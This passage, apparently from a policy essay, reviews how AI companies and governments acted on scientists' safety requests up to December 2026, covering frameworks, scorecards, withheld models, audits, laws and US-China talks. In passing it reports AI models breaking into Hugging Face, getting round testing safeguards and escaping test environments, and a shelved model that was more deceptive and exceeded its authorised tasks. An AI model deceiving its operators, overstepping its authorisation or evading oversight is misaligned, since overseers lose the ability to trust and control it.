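Twenty companies eventually signed, including three from China (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). By late 2025, eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies. Two of Zhipu's leaders had signed statements from the Dialogues, but as of July 2026 the company, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework, which would have let outsiders check its plans.

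In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed domestic commitments on matters such as testing and safety teams. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has published a framework of its own.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit and a month before the Oxford meeting. OpenAI followed that December. The idea therefore did not originate with the summit or the Dialogues, though the summit spread it to more companies.

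Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe how a complete framework would work:

1. The company decides how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm.
2. It works out how a model could cause that harm, and picks a measurable sign of danger, such as success at a hacking test.
3. It sets a threshold for that sign and a matching standard for its safeguards.
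4. It tests each model. If the model reaches the threshold, the safeguards must meet the standard.
5. If they can't, the company stops developing or releasing the model until they can.

Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone will use its model for a disastrous cyberattack. Its analysts estimate that, without safeguards, a model able to pass a certain hacking test would raise the chance to 1 in 100. The safeguards must cut the risk tenfold, which means stopping at least 90 per cent of attempted attacks if all are equally likely to succeed. A careful company would aim higher, because these estimates could be wrong and the next model might improve suddenly.

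OpenAI followed a less numerical version of these steps in 2026. Under its framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that after further tests the company concluded that Astra met this definition, the first of its models to do so. Astra therefore required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released it within days.

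The NIH Guidelines follow the same logic, but the NIH wrote those rules and had to certify the weakened bacteria. OpenAI wrote its own threshold, ran the tests and decided the safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework that summer, after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

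### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues checked whether the sixteen companies had kept their White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence of each through the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

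The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the items. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

A zero meant that the researchers had found no public proof, so a company with excellent but secret security would have received one. Some high scores were equally misleading. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produced either.

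The study is least able to settle whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House commitments partly described what those companies were doing anyway. The White House also created no way to monitor the results.

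Stelling and colleagues set a much harder test, using 65 criteria to compare twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so known methods could have made up much of the shortfall.

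The findings explain why outsiders have trouble catching a breach. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk in terms that others could check. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but these would cover only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

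Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, made the strongest commitment to external audits. These results may reflect better management, but a company far from building a dangerous model also gives up less by promising strict controls on one.

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June and survey answers from five of the companies. The previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, covered eight companies.

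| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

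Four of the eight companies graded both times scored lower in July, and only Meta scored higher. Some of the change may be due to the grading method, because the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

The institute is not neutral, since one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement on superintelligence. Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who both campaign for tighter control of AI, sat on the panel. But Wang and colleagues, who used a different method and had no such stake, also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google highest.

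xAI's position is striking because its founder, Elon Musk, signed both the 2015 letter and the call for a pause in 2023. The reviewers found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. No procedure connected its danger thresholds to decisions about release, so a model could cross one without any consequence.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy came closest to a standing moratorium. It tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

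Anthropic (2026) removed that obligation in the third version of its policy, released on 24 February. The company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive said it made no sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

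Supporters and critics disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, notes that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many well-informed outsiders still saw the change as a broken commitment, and that some now considered all such promises worthless.

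The defence is right about the text, but it also shows how little the promise could do. Companies are most tempted to skip a safeguard when they face competition, and a rule that gives way to competition offers no protection then. By contrast, the San Francisco laboratory in the 1977 insulin race destroyed its clones because it could not rewrite the NIH Guidelines.

The Future of Life Institute said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause by themselves, and that some now made their restraint depend on what competitors did. If each of four companies may relax its safeguards once another has done so, the least careful one can set the standard for all. Axios observed that companies had begun weakening their commitments before governments had a durable replacement for the voluntary system.

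Yet Anthropic delayed training twice later in 2026, even though its policy no longer required a pause. A strict promise would not have guaranteed that the company stopped. Removing the promise mainly took away a public standard that outsiders could have used to judge the decision.

### Weaker rules and late reports

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six. The new text was weaker. The draft had committed the company to letting outside experts test its safeguards, whereas the final version said only that xAI "may" show such experts unredacted copies of its publications. It had also promised to notify the police immediately in certain cases, and this too became something the company "may" do. Stelling and colleagues found no explanation for these changes. Anthropic, by contrast, gave extensive public reasons when it dropped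 its pause.

Stelling and colleagues judged that some commitments in Google DeepMind's safety framework had become weaker or less specific between its second and third versions. The Future of Life Institute, however, credited the company with extending the framework to manipulation, misaligned behaviour and models that only its own staff use.

Some developers have released models before publishing safety reports on them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report in April, explaining that the first release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a report in August. The public can still learn from a late report, but cannot use it to object before the release.

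Military policy changed more completely. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, and all four reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept some limits, and it gave stronger evidence of conviction than signing a principle does when it lost a Pentagon contract for refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. It cited concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

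But developers struggle to enforce limits on a customer that works in secret. When reporters asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He still maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a person had made the final decision.

### Models held back

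Developers have also held back releases they could have made. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for as little as $50. The company judged it too dangerous for unrestricted release. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. The US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days, so that suspension was not voluntary.

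OpenAI's clearest case of changed conduct is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

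This was a real sacrifice in a market where new models arrive every few weeks. Sam Altman had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down about two weeks earlier, which may have made the decision easier to defend. But OpenAI attributed the decision to its own tests, and it also had a commercial reason, since few businesses want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

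OpenAI has since described its precautions as routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company uses isolated computers during research, runs alignment tests and monitors models closely when staff use them, and protects against misuse after release. OpenAI also says stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

A developer can still use a model that it withholds from customers. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed in September that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A model like that can also help to build its successor, which worried the scientists who wrote about self-improving systems in 2017 and 2024. Delaying a release therefore protects the public from misuse but does much less to prevent a loss of control inside the company.

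The safety case that the Dialogues proposed in Venice does cover that earlier stage, because developers could be required to have one approved before training a model further. OpenAI published similar guidelines on the day Reuters reported the shelving of GPT-6.1. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says its guidelines reflect what it has learned so far. It may not have taken the idea from Venice, because engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

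### Testing a competitor's models

A company's own safety tests are easier to trust if a rival can repeat them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic examined four OpenAI models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* says Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. The exercise seems to have been more than advertising, since the first finding was awkward for Anthropic.

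In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic nearly made the arrangement formal. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* places the talks before that summer's security incidents. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the deal would have been legally binding. Each company would have tested the other's models for weaknesses and dangers, with access only to models already on sale, and promised not to keep the other's data.

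Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage and then lapsed. He sees a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape, but the tests completed in 2025 are evidence against such a broad conclusion. The proposed deal was also modest. It excluded unreleased models, so neither company could have used it to stop a dangerous launch. Its main novelty was that either company could have sued if the other broke the agreement, which no signatory of a scientists' statement can do.

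In September, OpenAI said it was working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Amodei's essay that month gave public support to talks that were already under way. The three companies had discussed creating a standards body before he published it, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

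It more plausibly influenced one later change. On 16 November, nine weeks after Amodei had asked for embedded evaluators, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, conversations with employees, settling disputes and publishing the results.

In this case, OpenAI accepted a specific public request, and outsiders can see that the work has begun. OpenAI might have brought in evaluators anyway after its security failures, but its arrangement closely matches the one Amodei described. However, the request came from the head of a rival company, and the scientists at the Dialogues had been asking for independent audits since 2023 without such a quick response.

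### Auditors by the end of the year

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord at first set no dates for its audits.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The promises remain voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

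After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to expect closer scrutiny of their safety practices and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. That scrutiny could make companies keep the promises they have already made, but it also gives them a motive to make fewer or vaguer ones.

Whether Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI hire independent auditors will be a fairly clean test of what makes developers change their conduct. Scientists had been asking for independent audits for years when Stelling and colleagues assessed the three companies' frameworks, yet none of the frameworks committed to them. If all three companies hire an auditor by the White House's deadline, they will have done so within weeks of its request.

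## Have governments done what the statements asked?

Most government action on AI safety, like the White House's December deadlines for auditors, depends on the companies' consent. The European Union and California have passed laws that bind frontier AI developers, but no international agreement binds them. The United States dropped its first reporting rule after less than fifteen months. The table lists the main requests from the International Dialogues and the closest government action on each so far.

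| Request | Closest government act by December 2026 | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of powerful models (Oxford, 2023) | Developers must notify the European Commission of their largest models | Yes, in the EU |
| Independent audits (Oxford, 2023) | Nine states and nine companies support outside evaluation in a declaration signed in Paris | No |
| Red lines (Oxford, 2023; Beijing, 2024) | No international agreement | No |
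| Outside approval of a safety case (Venice, 2024) | Under an EU code, developers send the Commission a safety report before release | In part, because the Commission can act on the report but does not approve it |
| A body to coordinate emergencies (Venice, 2024) | A planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents | No |
| Delayed release while defenders repair weaknesses (London, 2026) | Developers may give the US government up to 30 days' early access | Officially not |

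### Summits, institutes and a report

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 produced the broadest agreement. In its declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on research and left each country to write its own rules.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made their commitments on safety frameworks. Ministers agreed to work out together which levels of risk would count as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit of February 2025, but that summit produced no shared thresholds. Donald Trump had returned to office by then, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The hosts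 had already renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and in New Delhi in February 2026 it became the AI Impact Summit.

The G7 countries have also struggled to keep attention on frontier models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the G7 meeting in Évian, France, that June, where heads of AI companies joined the leaders for a working lunch. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. None of their texts mentioned the G7's reporting framework for AI developers, which their ministers had updated the month before.

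Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names and are now the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. They can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and neither can block a release. CAISI made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The institutes can still find dangerous flaws, but they have a reason to avoid offending the developers they rely on for access.

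The Bletchley participants also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts summarise the evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm. They make no policy recommendations, so a government can accept all the findings without acting on any of them. The report's value is that it gives officials a common account of the risks. Tanner and colleagues report that some policy experts at a private discussion in July 2026 thought international forums were converging on the same list of risks, partly because of this report and a similar one for the UN.

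Bengio had signed the extinction statement and convened the Oxford meeting before the first edition appeared. His appointment gave him a regular way to brief governments, which signing the statement had not. The appointment is evidence that officials respected the scientists who were worried about AI, though they chose him for his scientific standing as well as his views.

### A presidential order that lasted until the next president

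President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the government about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence.

This came close to the registration that the scientists at the first Dialogue wanted. But they published their statement a day after Biden signed the order, so it cannot have prompted him. The order seems more like the next step after the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from companies that summer.

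Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His party had promised this in its election platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation. Scientists' opinions had not changed, but the election had replaced the president who was willing to act on them. Trump could easily undo the order because Congress had never voted on it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has proved more durable. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. All developers of such models have to publish a summary of their training data. Most must also document how the models work, but the Act exempts open-source models from this unless they are among the riskiest. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also:

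- notify the European Commission within two weeks
- test the model, including by attacking it
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. None of the scientists' statements carried comparable penalties.

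The Commission first proposed the Act in April 2021, so the statements of 2023 did not prompt it, but they may have affected the part on general-purpose models. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act published an open letter responding to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. They considered parts of the institute's letter alarmist but agreed with its central message that very powerful AI needed political attention, and they promised rules for such AI. Lawmakers drafting a law have rarely acknowledged a statement so directly.

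Even so, ChatGPT was probably the more important cause. EU governments had begun adding general-purpose AI to the text in 2022, and millions of people were using ChatGPT by the time the pause letter appeared. The extinction statement came too late to shape the Parliament's position, because parliamentary committees had approved rules for large models nineteen days earlier, on 11 May 2023.

Scientists had more control over the details. The Commission asked independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting of a code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act. Under the code, a developer sends the Commission a report before releasing a model, which includes its reasons for judging the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

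But concern about competitiveness has also led the EU to delay some of its rules. Tanner and colleagues report that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed by 16 months the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The delay does not cancel the duties for the most powerful models.

### California turns promises into duties

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely, much as the Oxford signatories had wanted. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio had publicly supported the bill, but other prominent computer scientists, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, opposed it. Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of how the state should regulate frontier models. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency,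 and Newsom credited it when he signed a milder law, SB 53, that September.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

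The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already promised to publish frameworks. Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can now be fined up to $1 million. That is a small amount for the largest developers. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion. SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have prevented Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

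California's law is good evidence that scientists can influence legislation. They influenced this law through a report that the governor commissioned after he vetoed the bill supported by the best-known signatories of the AI statements.

Both laws decide which models to cover largely by the number of calculations used to train them. That number is easy to check, but the threshold goes out of date as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The Commission can designate a smaller model as risky on other grounds. California's definition has no such provision, so the state's legislature would have to change the threshold.

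### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Closest earlier request |
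|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | It sets no binding federal safety standards | Government testing of advanced models |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | The Oxford demand that developers convince a regulator |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Dario Amodei's plan for pacing |

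The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the industry's own critics want, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. Amodei estimated in September that dangerous groups of AI agents could arrive in six to twelve months.

None of the three bills is likely to pass in its present form soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will expire. The Democrats' victory in November makes new versions more likely to get a hearing, but Trump could veto them. If one becomes law, the midterm elections will probably be part of the reason, whatever scientists say in the meantime.

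### A vetting framework that few people have read

Trump has declined to regulate frontier AI, but his administration has set up a system for examining it. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which has officials use a classified process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order rules out any compulsory licence and gives no purpose for those 30 days beyond identifying covered models. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work, while CAISI's parent agency, which has the testing experience, is only consulted.

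Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Three days later the White House met large technology companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, then described the framework's exemption for cheaper open models. This exemption would spare small developers a burden, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

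The secrecy has drawn criticism from supporters of both parties. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. In October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). It was still unpublished a week later, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose access to the models it most needs to test.

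Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) similarly describes the review as voluntary in name only. Both descriptions have merit, because the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in the same month as Trump's order, and developers who saw this may not feel free to refuse an invitation. But outsiders cannot tell whether the government is applying a strict standard, a lenient one or none.

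The London Dialogue had asked for something similar in April, a delayed release to give defenders time to repair weaknesses. Trump's order came six weeks later and set up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can coordinate such repairs. The Dialogue may have influenced the order, but the White House had a closer example in Anthropic, which had already restricted its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. The order came before the July break-ins and the AI employees' statement that month, so neither can have caused it.

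Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that works against another of the scientists' aims. It directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, so a company that sets its own red lines on military use now risks losing its federal contracts.

### Washington and Beijing

In the first notable agreement on AI between the United States and China, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't provide for inspections, and neither government had announced a plan to hand that decision to a machine, so it probably changed little in practice. It did show that the two governments could agree on something like a red line. The agreement is hard to credit to the Dialogues, because none of the five red lines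 from Beijing concerns nuclear command.

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed the notification system for incidents. The two presidents met in Washington days later and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that they would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

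Scientists in Venice had proposed a much fuller system. If AI agents running on Chinese servers broke into American hospitals, an American official could use the channel to ask Beijing what was happening. Under the Venice plan, Beijing would also have a register showing which company had built the model, and both sides would already have agreed on what to do next.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the notification system could become the first US-Chinese mechanism designed for AI crises. He thought it could work without much trust, because the two sides need only recognise that they share some weaknesses. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, doubted that the two countries would use it effectively and noted that it did not include private companies. A company will usually know about an incident before its government does, so this is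 a serious gap. Earlier hotlines also have a poor record. When American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

The two presidents had raised the idea of a dialogue two months before the July break-ins made an alert system look more urgent. Competition has limited how far they can go. On 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by harvesting their output, and China called the accusation groundless.

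In an essay on pacing published that week, Amodei called for cooperation with China and for continued limits on its supply of advanced chips. China's foreign ministry objected that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to ABC News. But Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the same week that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Chinese officials and former officials therefore seem more willing to discuss safety when an American proposal does not also aim to keep China behind.

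Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Bessent announced the main result on television after he returned. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

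This agreement goes further than the nuclear understanding because it covers all military decisions, but it is less precise. A person is "involved" if an officer approves each strike, and arguably also if an officer approved the targeting software a year earlier. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Only one side has described the agreement, so the other has no definite terms to keep.

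### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the easiest of the scientists' requests to check because it set a deadline. On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York, more than 200 people asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI and make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the signatories included ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though not those companies' chief executives.

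With less than four weeks left, no such agreement exists. The signatories had given governments a little over fifteen months, which is very little time to negotiate a treaty. They also did not specify the red lines, though many of them, including Zhang Ya-Qin, had signed the more specific list from Beijing in 2024. Leaving that list out probably attracted more signatories, but it meant that governments would have to negotiate what to ban before they could discuss how to enforce the bans.

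The United States was the largest obstacle. Two days after the Global Call appeared, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Transformer had already predicted that American opposition would keep the call from having much practical effect.

Other governments began asking for binding rules a year later. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Their stated reasons were that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

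This suggests that incidents moved governments more than warnings did. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the German Marshall Fund lists later cases involving models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026) attributes the pressure for new rules to both the incidents and researchers' warnings of extinction. The effects of the incidents and the warnings are hard to separate, because scientists had spent years explaining why it matters if a model escapes its test environment. Without those warnings, ministers might have treated the July break-in as an ordinary security failure.

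### The Paris Call

The closest thing to an international agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

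Some of the promises are fairly specific. Developers are to have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That covers the stage when a model helps to build its successor, before any customer has access to it. Governments are to offer employees confidential ways to report serious risks. All signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format.

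Other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents "would help". The signatories do not specify any behaviour that a model must never show, or any level of risk at which a developer must use the shutdown mechanism. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation that had helped to organise the Global Call, complained that the declaration was too weak. It was judging the result against its own demands, but the text supports its complaint.

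The Paris Call says it builds on the G7's work, the Seoul commitments, the September call by 21 countries, and a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September. It does not mention the Global Call or the Dialogues.

Scientists did influence the text by another route. Bengio asked that Security Council meeting for a common way to define and report AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Seven weeks later, the Paris signatories recognised the value of classifying incidents in similar ways and sharing information about serious ones. The evidence for a link is fairly strong because the signatories cite the meeting, but Sam Altman had asked for much the same thing there. Bengio was also speaking as co-chair of a UN scientific panel, which gave him a hearing that an open letter could not guarantee.

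### What the UN has planned

That panel has 40 members and a three-year mandate. In its first report, in July 2026, it warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about AI's risks is clear. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise their work.

Governments discussed the findings in Geneva that month at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 UN members. In consultations beforehand, most groups had ranked safety first, but governments had given priority to building up their own AI capacity. That choice is understandable for a country with few computers and no frontier developer, and it helps explain why a treaty on red lines attracted less official interest than the scientists had hoped.

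The two leading AI powers have meanwhile sought partners for other goals. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Tanner and colleagues see as part of an alternative institutional structure for governing AI. The two blocs will find it harder to agree on a rule if each prefers its own forum.

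On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was speaking at a summit in Barbados, where participants also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and repeated his request for negotiations on a treaty covering lethal autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

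His timetable would produce a framework almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline of 31 December 2026. His term ends on the same day as that deadline, so someone else will have to carry out the plan. Member states have so far authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

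## What made the 1975 rules enforceable, and does AI have an equivalent?

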